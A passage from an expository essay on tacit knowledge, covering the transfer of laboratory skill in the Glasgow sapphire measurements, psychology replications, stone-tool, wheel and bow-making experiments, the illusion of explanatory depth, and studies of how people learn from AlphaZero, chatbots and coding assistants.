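3. Set the crystal vibrating with an electric field, then switch the field off.
4. Use a laser to record how quickly the movement of one end dies away.

The crystal also loses energy to the thread, the clamp and any air left in the chamber. A low reading may therefore come from hanging the crystal badly rather than from the sapphire itself.

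In the summer of 1998, some of the Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 and worked with the group for 90 hours in one week. In mid-June they measured a Q of over 10⁸, the first that high in the West. They got a similar result with sapphire grown in America, so some people had been wrong to suspect that the Russians' success depended on special Russian crystals. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

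The leader of the Glasgow group thought they had mainly learned patience. Before, they had tended to accept a reading if they got it several times in a morning. Checkhov would go on for days, changing one thing after another by tiny amounts. He also spent less time on each attempt. The Glasgow group had been pumping out air for two and a half hours before every measurement, while he pumped for half as long and sought the best vacuum only for the final run. He hung the crystal on a very short thread, which was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy.

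Checkhov used fine Chinese silk where the Glasgow group had used steel piano wire, and he greased it in one of two ways. He either coated a thicker thread with lard, wiped most of it off, and briefly hung the crystal in that thread to leave a thin line of grease for the silk to sit in, or he ran the silk across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method but found that only some people had suitable skin. They recorded a switch "from George-grease back to Fred-grease" in their notebook.

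Braginsky and his colleagues had published some of this. Their 1985 book mentions the importance of a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal. It also shows a crystal on a very short thread, but as with the laser's circuit diagram, readers could easily assume the thread wasn't drawn to scale.

### Unsaid or unsayable

Collins uses the sapphire measurements to distinguish five kinds of knowledge that a visit can pass on. Some of the examples below come from his study of lasers.

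| Kind | Why someone with only the written report lacks it | Example | Could someone write it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The experimenter keeps it back, or the journal has no space for it | Laser builders answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing | Yes |
| Mismatched salience | The two sides focus on different things, so one doesn't mention it and the other doesn't ask | The crystal hangs on a very short thread | Yes, once they realise that it needs saying |
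| Ostensive | People have to see it or feel it | How much grease to leave on the thread | Not fully in words |
| Unrecognised | Neither side knows that it matters | The wire in the laser has to be short | Yes, once someone discovers that it matters |
| Uncognised or uncognisable | People do it without knowing how they do it | Speaking a first language grammatically | Disputed |

Most of these are things that people could say but haven't. Once physicists knew about the laser's wire, they could tell each other to keep it short. It may even be possible to put the greasing into words. One of the experimenters told Collins that with too much grease the crystal wobbles, and with too little the thread sticks and slips. He judged the amount by looking at the band of grease on the crystal, but someone with a sensitive enough balance might be able to weigh it. Even if the right amount can only be shown,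 knowing it may still be knowledge of a fact, like Hazlett's knowledge of what a house wren looks like.

Only the last kind might be impossible to put into words even in principle. Some people think science will eventually explain abilities like speaking a language in terms of the brain, while others think such abilities are essentially social and brain science will never explain them. Collins doesn't try to settle this, because he thinks such knowledge played no major part in the sapphire measurements. The case is therefore good evidence that scientists leave a lot out of their reports, but it does little to show that they couldn't have included it.

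Thornton (2006), in *Tacit knowledge as the unifying factor in evidence based medicine*, argues more generally that instructions must always leave something unsaid. A recipe may fail because its author has left out a step that any experienced cook would fill in without thinking. The British cookery writer Delia Smith tried to leave out as little as possible, and her instructions for toast have nine stages. But Thornton argues, following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that no set of instructions can fully specify what counts as following it correctly.

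Collins had made a similar point about algebra. A pupil has to know that *x* means the same in chalk as in ink, and on Tuesday as on Monday, but that it can stand for a different number in the next problem. Nobody could list every rule like this. The argument resembles Ryle's example of the pupil who accepted each premise but couldn't draw the conclusion. It may well be sound, but it applies to all written instructions, including the many recipes that people follow successfully, so it can't explain why the articles about lasers failed.

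In a later book, Collins grouped tacit knowledge by how strongly it resists being put into words. He rated skills such as typing as only moderately resistant because, although typists slow down if they think about the rules they first learned, a machine could follow explicit rules quickly. Thornton objects that a machine's abilities are no evidence of how a typist knows where the keys are. Pavese's two calculators suggest why Thornton is right, since instructions that one system can carry out may be useless to another. Whether anyone can describe a task completely is therefore a separate question from whether a learner could use the description.

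An unwritten skill can die out with the people who have it. In 1995 Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on such skills, which could be lost if the people who have them trained no successors.

### Taking Moscow's word for it

The visits also gave the Glasgow physicists confidence in the Russians. After a few days in Moscow they were convinced that the high readings were real, though they hadn't seen one. In the months after Checkhov's first visit to Glasgow, they spent three weeks testing a piece of sapphire he had left with them. They tried 20 ways of hanging it and never got a reading above about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked the notebooks in Moscow and replied that this piece wasn't as good as he had said. The Glasgow group went on trusting him,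 though Collins remarks that in research on the paranormal, people would treat an exchange like this as almost a disproof.

Their leader said that when you work with someone for a week, "you either trust them or you don't," but he also gave reasons for his trust. Checkhov would predict that a change would make the reading worse, and when they made it, the reading got worse. Even someone who hadn't met the Russians had reasons to believe them. Their result didn't conflict with any law of physics, and mistakes in this experiment usually make Q look too low, so failures elsewhere didn't count heavily against it. A reductionist about testimony, who wants positive grounds for trusting a speaker, could find many in this case.

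Without this trust the group might have given up. Another physicist told Collins that helium–neon lasers take so much patience to get going that "if you didn't know that this laser could lase, you would never believe it". Collins argues that in Glasgow trust came before the replication and made it possible, although people usually think of a successful replication as a reason to trust the original result.

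Part of what the group gained was therefore ordinary factual knowledge from someone they had good reason to believe. They learned that the measurement was possible and that it took days of small adjustments. Collins thinks scientists could put more of this in their articles. He suggests reporting how long an experiment took to work the first time and how many attempts it usually takes now. He admits this would look like weakness by the current conventions of scientific writing.

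### Psychologists following a protocol

The TEA laser laboratories were copying a device they wanted to improve or use. Scientists also repeat experiments to check whether the original result was right. Peterson and Panofsky (2021) argue in *Self-correction in science* that debates about replication have neglected the difference between these motives. Such checks have become especially important in psychology since the early 2010s, when several well-known findings failed to replicate.

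For *Replication After Collins* (2025), Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues followed 16 replication projects, mostly in psychology, that two Dutch research funders had paid for. They interviewed the lead researcher of each project and about 20 others, and watched six of the teams at work. Many researchers had expected to follow the original instructions exactly. One, Susan (the names are pseudonyms), found that "every time I read it, I read something different." Another, Celine, thought the paper she was repeating reported details well, but said her team couldn't have repeated its analysis without talking to the people who wrote it.

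Some of the experiments also depended on how the experimenter behaved. In Susan's, the experimenter had to stress the participants by being strict and cold. Her assistant learned to do this by imitating Susan and practising. Susan also liked her trainees to go through the experiment as participants, so that they knew how it felt. In another project, a new assistant was told that she had to "get a feeling" for an eye-tracking device and should practise on a roommate.

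These teams tried much harder than the laser builders to write everything down, because many psychologists now publish their materials, data and computer code. Yet a manager who ran several recent replications said he still had to ask the people who wrote the protocols what they meant, sometimes by video call. This suggests that secrecy and lack of space don't explain everything that reports leave out. But the calls may just have been a quick way to clear up a few unclear sentences, so they don't show that anything was impossible to write down.

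Psychologists have no equivalent of the smoking wall. As Celine said, if an effect fails to appear, either the team did something differently or the original result was a fluke. Many teams therefore decided in advance what would count as success. One team argued over whether 50% or 75% of participants had to behave as predicted, and chose 75% partly because reviewers would prefer it. Agreeing on a threshold can prevent later arguments but doesn't show that the experimenter had the necessary skill.

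*A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* presents a preliminary analysis comparing a large set of psychology replications by how much expertise they required. Replications that required at least moderate expertise usually found an effect close to zero, while those that required little or none did so less often. We would expect this pattern if the replicators lacked some of the original researchers' skill, but also if the more demanding studies were more often wrong in the first place.

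### Would a better article have been enough?

The laboratories Collins studied decided for themselves whether to contact an expert, so he had no control group of similar laboratories working only from a written report. A laboratory that failed with articles and succeeded after a visit had also had extra months of practice. Visitors also brought materials, as when Checkhov gave the Glasgow group the silk thread. Collins chose lasers partly because they suited his argument. The technique was new, so the physicists couldn't have learned much of what they needed during their training.

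Laboratories could also succeed without visits. In July 1999, a month after the breakthrough in Glasgow, an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Russian result, using tungsten wire. Collins had accepted in his first study that a laboratory might reinvent the TEA laser without any help. A British laboratory and a French one had each built a more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians.

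The early articles about the laser were also poor instructions. Their authors mainly wanted to show that they had done the work first, and some readers thought the articles would mislead anyone who tried to use them. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that you publish enough to show that you have done something, but never enough to let anyone else do it. A physicist's failure to build a laser from such an article is therefore weak evidence of what they could do with a good article.

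A better article appeared while Collins was working on the study, with scale drawings, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American university laboratory set out to build a laser from it, and began by telephoning the authors to check that the required precision was correct. Collins didn't yet know whether the laser would work. Even if it did, one laboratory couldn't show whether the article would have been enough without the call. To find out, researchers would have to give many similar learners the same instructions and let only some of them talk to an expert, which is much easier with tasks simpler than building a laser.

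## Experiments on teaching, watching and copying

Striking a sharp flake from a stone is one such task. Early humans made their simplest tools, which archaeologists call Oldowan, in this way, and some researchers think that even these were too hard to learn without help. In 2015 Thomas Morgan and colleagues compared five ways of learning to make them. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* describes the conditions, which allowed more and more communication:

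1. Learners had no tutor and had to work out the method from finished tools.
2. They watched a trained tutor who made no attempt to teach.
3. The tutor taught them, but only with very basic visual signals.
4. The tutor could use gestures freely.
5. The tutor could use gestures and speech.

People passed on the skill more efficiently with each step up this list, although the advantage of adding speech wasn't statistically significant. Each condition had only six to eight tutor-and-learner trials, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from speech.

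Teaching therefore seems to help with even a simple manual skill. But the experiment didn't test telling by itself, because the tutors who spoke could also gesture, and the learners still had to hit the stones themselves. Stout (2005) thinks it is a mistake to talk of "transmitting" technical skills at all, because learners have to develop them over time by working with the materials, and other people can only support them. This is close to Grimm's view that the hearer always has some work to do.

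In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, Zwirner and Thornton (2015) asked people to make baskets and found that teaching was useful but not essential. Even people working alone refined their designs over several attempts. They attribute this to people's ability to reason about cause and effect. Zwirner and Thornton expect finished objects to be much harder to copy when their construction gives few clues to how they work.

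### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Bows and kayaks may be too complicated for one person to invent. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) outlines two theories of how people came to have them. The "cognitive niche" hypothesis is that people invent and refine tools within a lifetime, and must understand how the tools work to do this and to teach others. Under the "cultural niche" hypothesis, improvements accumulate over generations among people who often don't know why the improvements work.

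In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested the cultural niche hypothesis on students in Lille, using a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. Each of its four spokes had a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, so there were 20,736 possible arrangements. The wheel spins more easily when the weights are close to the axle, but it gets a better start when those at the top and on the right are further out, so the fastest wheel is a compromise.

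The students worked in chains of five:

1. Each student after the first saw the last two arrangements that the previous student had tried, with their speeds.
2. She had five attempts to make the wheel go faster.
3. She then looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.
4. The next student saw her last two arrangements.

Across 14 chains, the average speed on a student's last attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first student to about 146 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. But the fifth students understood the wheel no better than the first. On average, they made 4.5 correct predictions out of ten, compared with 4.6 for the first students. Random guessing would have produced about 3.3, because each question had three possible answers, including "no difference".

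The students in these chains passed on factual knowledge, since each learned that certain arrangements had produced certain speeds. A student could know this without understanding why it was so, just as Campbell's son knew that the wiring had caused the fire without understanding why. Unlike him, she could use what she had learned to build a fast wheel and to look for a faster one among similar arrangements.

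### Passing on a theory

Another 14 chains did the same task, but each student could also write a short theory of what made the wheel fast and pass it on. Speed improved at a similar rate. Understanding again barely changed, though the last students in these chains did slightly better than those in the chains without theories.

The theories were often incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who received one, 15 read that the weights should be near the axle, and 17 read that weights at the top and right give a better start. Only six received a theory that covered both principles, and the other 18 received something irrelevant. Compared with students who received no theory, those who read about one principle understood it better but understood the other one worse.

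This seems to have happened because the theories affected which wheels students tried. Students who had read that the weights should be near the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they had little chance to see how unbalanced wheels behaved. Students without a theory who happened to build only balanced wheels showed the same gap in their understanding. So a true explanation can leave learners worse off in one respect if they mistake it for the whole explanation and stop experimenting.

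### Two attempts to repeat the result

François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon read about the wheel experiment while writing a paper that argued for the importance of understanding. Their response, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, describes a problem with the test. "No difference" was never the right answer, but students might have assumed that each of the three answers would be right about a third of the time. If so, they would have chosen it several times and lost marks whatever they understood. This would have lowered scores at every point in the chain and might have hidden a modest improvement.

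The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel, wrote a longer test without that option, and added a group of people who never worked with the wheel. This time both understanding and speed rose along the chains. People who worked on the wheel without help from a predecessor also came to understand it better, whereas those who never worked with it understood less. So at least some of the improvement seems to have come from trying things out rather than from what earlier people passed on.

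In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. Everyone could pass on a theory. In six chains, the experimenter also asked people to explain their reasoning as they worked. In another six, people passed on their best two arrangements instead of their last two. Neither change made a clear difference.

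Speed rose again, and scores on the prediction test rose slightly. The written theories improved from the first person to the fourth but got worse with the fifth, probably because the fifth person knew nobody would read theirs. People who built faster wheels tended to write better theories, but they did no better on the prediction test. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed, because people had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

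The criticism is fair, but the written theories are also an imperfect measure of understanding. Someone who receives a good theory can add a detail and repeat the rest, as Campbell's son repeats what his father told him. Someone whose wheel happens to go fast can describe where its weights are without seeing why they work there. To test understanding properly, researchers could give people a new problem, such as a wheel with six spokes or a track that starts with a steep drop.

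Together, the three experiments support a weaker conclusion than the one Derex and colleagues drew. People can improve something while understanding only part of how it works, and their understanding may or may not grow in the process. Olivier Morin, who wasn't involved in the Lille study, makes a similar point in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*. "Learners do not tinker at random," he says, and the students did mostly avoid arrangements that would make the wheel both harder to spin and slower to start.

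The experiments were also very unlike the conditions in which people historically developed technology. A "generation" lasted about half an hour or less. In Lille and Gothenburg, participants set the weights with sliders on a computer while an experimenter moved the real ones, and some in Gothenburg were surprised that there was a real wheel in front of them. The participants' lives didn't depend on the result, and they had all learned some physics at school. Högberg and colleagues point out that someone who makes a bow for hunting has handled wood and string since childhood.

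### What bow makers know about bows

Jacob Harris and Brian Wood interviewed people with that experience, the Hadza of north-central Tanzania, some of whom still get much of their food by hunting and gathering. Over 95% of Hadza men own a bow. Boys as young as three start to make their own bows by copying their elders, and they are highly proficient by early adulthood.

According to Arizona State University, the researchers questioned 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, from five camps. They asked how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise of the shot. For example, would the arrow go faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow were harder to pull, or if the string sat further from the inside of the bow? The researchers then compared the answers with what engineers and experimenters have found.

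The bow makers understood some of these effects but not others. Older men gave no better answers than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out. The makers seemed to choose some features of the bows out of custom rather than to get the best performance.

The bow study is better evidence than the wheel experiment that people can have know-how, and pass it from one generation to the next, without fully understanding it. The men had made working bows for years, much as the laser builders kept a wire short because the other laboratory had. But the interviews tested only what the men could predict when asked. A bow maker might still respond correctly to a stiff piece of wood in his hands, just as ball players respond to a ball without knowing what their eyes are doing. The men also understood some of the effects. Harris thinks the two hypotheses are compatible, and that causal knowledge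 may matter for some parts of a bow and not for others.

The gaps in their understanding would matter more if conditions changed. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives the example of manioc, a root that people in some places prepare in several steps without knowing what each step is for. This works as long as they have the usual roots and equipment. If they had to change the method, they would need to know which steps they could safely leave out. The paper returns to Plato's traveller, who is better off knowing why the road he has chosen is the one to Larissa. A Hadza bow maker who had to use an unfamiliar wood would be in a similar position, although he could also make several bows and keep the one that shot best.

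Philosophers who write about testimony have paid little attention to learning of this kind. Mueller notes in *The Transmission of Cumulative Cultural Knowledge* that they usually imagine one speaker telling one hearer something, while a child in a traditional society learns from many people over several years. She imitates what they do, chooses whom to copy, and sometimes gets deliberate lessons. Neil Levy and Mark Alfano have argued that such a learner gets no credit under standard theories of knowledge, because she copies others instead of thinking for herself.

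Mueller replies that copying can be a sensible way to learn. Nobody has time to rediscover everything, and learning by trial and error which plants are edible could be fatal. Learners deserve credit if they are sensitive to when and whom they should copy, because this helps their group spread knowledge safely and with little effort. Mueller's argument is about factual knowledge, but he expects much of it to apply to skills too. If it does, it weakens Carter and Pritchard's claim that a boy who changes a light bulb by following his father's instructions doesn't know how to change one, because relying on the right person would be part of what the boy does well.

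### Watching someone else do it

Most people also say they prefer to learn by watching. In *Easier Seen Than Done*, Kardas and O'Brien (2018) asked 500 people about learning new skills, and 72% said that watching someone else was more effective than instructions or other kinds of help. The researchers suspected that watching makes people overconfident.

The first experiment used a trick in which someone whips a tablecloth off a table without disturbing the dishes. About 1,000 people rated their chances of doing this at the first attempt, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had watched a five-second video of the trick once gave an average rating of 3.1, and those who had watched it 20 times gave 3.9. Spending a minute instead of five seconds on written instructions made no significant difference, and neither did having longer to think.

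Kardas and O'Brien then checked whether the extra confidence was justified, using three skills that people could try on the spot:

- 193 people watched someone throw a dart into the bull's-eye. Some predicted their score for one throw, and the others made the throw.
- 100 people watched someone do the moonwalk, predicted how strangers would rate their own attempt, and then did it on camera.
- 270 people watched someone play a game in which they had to trace a shape on a trackpad with the movements reversed, rather like H.M.'s star in the mirror. They predicted their score and then played once.

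| Average score | Predicted, after 1 viewing | Predicted, after 20 viewings | Actual, after 1 viewing | Actual, after 20 viewings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darts (0–100 points) | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Moonwalk (rated 1–10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing game (0–100%) | 56 | 68 | 48 | 49 |

In all three cases, people who had watched 20 times expected to do better than people who had watched once, but none of the small differences in actual performance was statistically significant.

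A further experiment suggested that this happens because repeated viewing helps people follow which steps to take but can't show them how those steps feel. When people held the juggling pins after watching someone juggle, their confidence grew less than if they had only watched. This fits Cath's example of Stephanie, who can watch a violinist and learn that this is a way to play. Watching him twenty times might give her a more detailed idea of that way, but she would still lack what he has gained from practice.

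The experiments show that people's confidence was a poor guide to what they could do straight away, which could be dangerous with a riskier skill than the moonwalk. They don't show that watching is useless. Everyone saw the video at least once, so the experiments compared a little watching with a lot, rather than with none. People also had only one attempt. Someone who had watched the moonwalk 20 times might improve faster once she began to practise, and a beginner at stone tools who can alternate between watching and striking is in a better position than either group.

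The same mistake affects how people judge others. In later experiments, which Wald (2020) presented on a poster, people decided how much of a ten-cent bonus to give someone who had tried a skill and failed. They were harsher if they had watched a successful performance 20 times instead of once. They were also harsher if they knew that the person who failed had watched it 20 times, although the extra watching wouldn't have helped. Trying the skill themselves made them more lenient. A teacher who has forgotten what it was like to be a beginner may make a similar mistake.

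### Explaining how a zip works

People also overestimate how well they understand things. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described this in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
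3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of these work, and rated themselves again.
4. They tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism.
5. They read an expert's explanation and gave another rating.

Ratings were higher before people wrote their explanations than afterwards. Later researchers have reported the same illusion in experts and in children.

Rozenblit and Keil also found that people overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, such as the names of capital cities, or of procedures, such as cooking pasta. This gives some support to the idea that understanding differs from knowing isolated facts, at least in how easily people can check whether they have it. People usually notice at once when they can't remember the capital of Australia, but someone who can open and close a zip may not notice that she doesn't know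 what the slider does to the teeth.

The finding about procedures seems to conflict with the moonwalk experiment, in which people misjudged what they could do. The results probably differ because most adults have cooked pasta many times, but few have practised the moonwalk. People may judge their know-how fairly well for tasks they have done before, and badly for tasks they have only watched.

Part of the illusion may arise because the word "how" is ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves carry sound. If people rate their understanding of a zip partly by how well they can use one, their ratings will be too high. Rozenblit and Keil trained participants to use the rating scale, which should have reduced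 this confusion but may not have removed it.

In three preregistered studies, Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people who tried to explain one thing also lowered their ratings of how well they understood things they hadn't explained. After explaining how a zip works, for example, they said they knew less about how snow forms. The usual explanation of the illusion, that people discover gaps in their understanding of something when they try to explain it, is therefore incomplete.

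The drop in ratings held up, but it is harder to interpret. Trying to explain a zip might make people realise that they tend to overrate themselves, or just make them less confident about everything. A lower rating therefore doesn't prove that the earlier one was wrong. To show that, researchers have to compare the ratings with how well people can explain the mechanism or answer questions about it.

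A well-known extension of the finding has replicated less well. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people's political views became more moderate after they tried to explain how a policy would work. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two later attempts to repeat this result, in 2021 and 2023, and both failed. These failures count against the claim about politics but not the original finding about zips and can openers.

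People under the illusion evidently have something like a feeling that things make sense, without much understanding. This doesn't show that anyone can understand without the feeling, so it doesn't refute the argument that understanding requires it. But a pupil who says "I see" may not understand, and a teacher learns more by asking her to explain the point or apply it to a new case, as Hills's list of abilities would suggest.

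People may also think they understand something because they could easily look it up or ask someone. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that this worsens the illusion of understanding when people can quickly get an explanation from a web search or an AI.

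## Experiments on what people learn from AI systems

AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and it plays far better than any person. It can show a player which move to make but can't explain in words why the move is good. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find ideas that the program uses and people don't, and to teach them to four grandmasters. Several of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which built AlphaZero.

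### Getting chess ideas out of AlphaZero

AlphaZero chooses moves with a neural network and a search. The network turns each position into thousands of numbers, which it uses to estimate who is winning and which moves look promising. The search then tries out sequences of moves and compares where they lead. Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in the numbers that went with good plans:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Such positions probably involve ideas that the program learned late in its training.
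2. For each position, they took the sequence of moves that the search rated best and several that it rated lower.
3. They looked for a set of weights, *v*, that gave the best sequence at least as high a score as the others at every step. The score is the sum of the network's numbers, each multiplied by its weight. If *z⁺* and *z⁻* are the numbers for the better and the worse sequence, then *v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻*. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.
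4. They kept the weights as small as possible overall, which tends to leave most of them at zero.

The researchers call each set of weights a concept. Many concepts were already familiar to chess players or applied to only one position, so they filtered the concepts in two ways.

The researchers first filtered the concepts by whether another player could learn them. For each concept, they found more positions that fitted the same weights. They then took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in less than a fifth of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. They kept the concept if this training improved the early version faster than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This removed 97.6% of the concepts.

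The second filter was novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%. A concept could pass this filter even if some player had already thought of it. Schut and colleagues say that the concepts often combine familiar ideas in positions where people wouldn't think of using them.

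In one position, for example, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, then brings it back to the square the grandmaster chose. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which leaves Black's king exposed. White can later give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and gain an advantage. If the pawn hadn't moved, the same sacrifice would lose.

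### Teaching four grandmasters

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first tried four puzzles for each concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
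|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two.

Schut and colleagues regard this only as a proof of concept because it involved so few players and puzzles. The study also lacked a control group. Schut and colleagues required the early version of AlphaZero to learn more from a concept's positions than from random ones, but they did not test the grandmasters this way. The grandmasters may have learned only that strange-looking moves were often right in these puzzles. The researchers mention this possibility, though they think players this good look for such moves anyway. A second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have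 helped to show whether the first group had learned more than that.

If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them from examples, without anyone naming or describing a concept to them. The researchers tried to describe one in their article but warned that their description might not capture all of it. The players' knowledge therefore resembles knowing the right amount of grease for the sapphire's thread, which physicists had to see for themselves. The grandmasters were also extremely well prepared, and Schut and colleagues suspect that weaker players would need a different kind of teaching.

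### Go and chess players since AlphaGo

Professional Go players have been learning from superhuman programs for longer, though not in an experiment. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. According to Scientific American, the quality of the professionals' decisions stayed much the same for 66 years, then began to rise after AlphaGo's victories. Players also started to try new moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, new moves were on average worse than familiar ones, but afterwards they were associated with better play.

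Some of this may be copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that people's moves began to match a similar program's choices much more often in 2017, when one became publicly available. A professional could memorise a good opening without knowing why it works, just as the students in Lille could reuse a fast wheel.

The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but a study described by Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) in *Computers and chess masters* also suggests that they did. Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new software didn't improve significantly, while players who had access did. People have still absorbed only a small part of what the programs can do. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human player has had a rating above 3,900, whereas a later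 version of AlphaGo reached 5,185.

Elite chess players seem to have gained less from AI than Go players. Bilalić and colleagues examined over 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players and found that programs like AlphaZero had made no significant difference to the best of them by 2021. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, had said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style", but a change of style doesn't necessarily make a player stronger. Chess players had been training with programs stronger than themselves since the early 2000s, so they probably had less left to gain than Go players did in 2016.

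### Answers and hints in a mathematics class

People who use chatbots usually want help with a task, and may learn little from getting it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. PsyPost gives the details. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, in which they practised in one of three ways:

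- with only their textbooks and notes;
- with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT;
- with GPT Tutor, which gave hints but was set up not to reveal the answer.

All the students later took a test without AI. KQED reports that students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than those with only books, but scored 17% worse on the test. Students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those with only books.

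The hints therefore prevented the harm but didn't produce any extra learning that the test could detect. The practice scores would have misled a teacher, since the students who did best in practice scored about the same on the test as those who had worked alone.

### Fractions without the chatbot

The chatbots of 2023 made many mistakes in mathematics, but *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that more accurate models would not solve the problem. Adults worked through a series of fraction problems, some of them with an AI in a sidebar that had been given the correct solutions in advance. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

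In the first version, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three problems, and the others solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who got too few of the earlier problems right, and weak participants with an AI could pass that check by asking it for answers. For the second version, the researchers tested everyone beforehand, and 585 people remained after exclusions. The gap was smaller, with scores of 71% and 77%, but still statistically significant. People who had used the AI also skipped slightly more problems, though in this version the difference could have been due to chance.

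The loss was greatest among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. The groups had done about equally well on the first test, but people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task, which paid the same however well they did.

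Those who asked the chatbot for answers probably missed the practice that the others were getting. Ten minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to make anyone forget how to subtract fractions. Someone who asks for 5/6 − 1/3 and gets 1/2 knows the answer, but she hasn't practised converting 1/3 to 2/6, the kind of step she will need in the next problem.

People without AI also saw the correct solution whenever they got a problem wrong, but they had tried the problem first, as the grandmasters had before they saw AlphaZero's moves. An answer that teaches very little to someone who asked for it to avoid trying can still teach something to a person who has just failed to find it.

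### Programmers learning a new library

Programmers often have to learn a new library, a collection of ready-made code for a particular purpose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and explaining the main ideas. The research was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells AI models that write code.

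The group with AI scored 17% lower on the quiz and wasn't significantly faster. Some people in that group spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them themselves.

The researchers also watched every screen recording and sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

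| How people used the AI | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then left more and more to it | 22 min | 35% |
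| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 31 min | 24% |

The top row is interesting because these people got the finished answer but then worked to understand it. However, only about 26 people were spread over the six rows, so each score comes from a handful of programmers. They had also again chosen their own approach, so the most curious ones may have been those who asked for explanations, and they might have done well on the quiz anyway.

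Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested whether people understand code they have just produced with AI. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that explained syntax and gave at most five lines of generic code at a time, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

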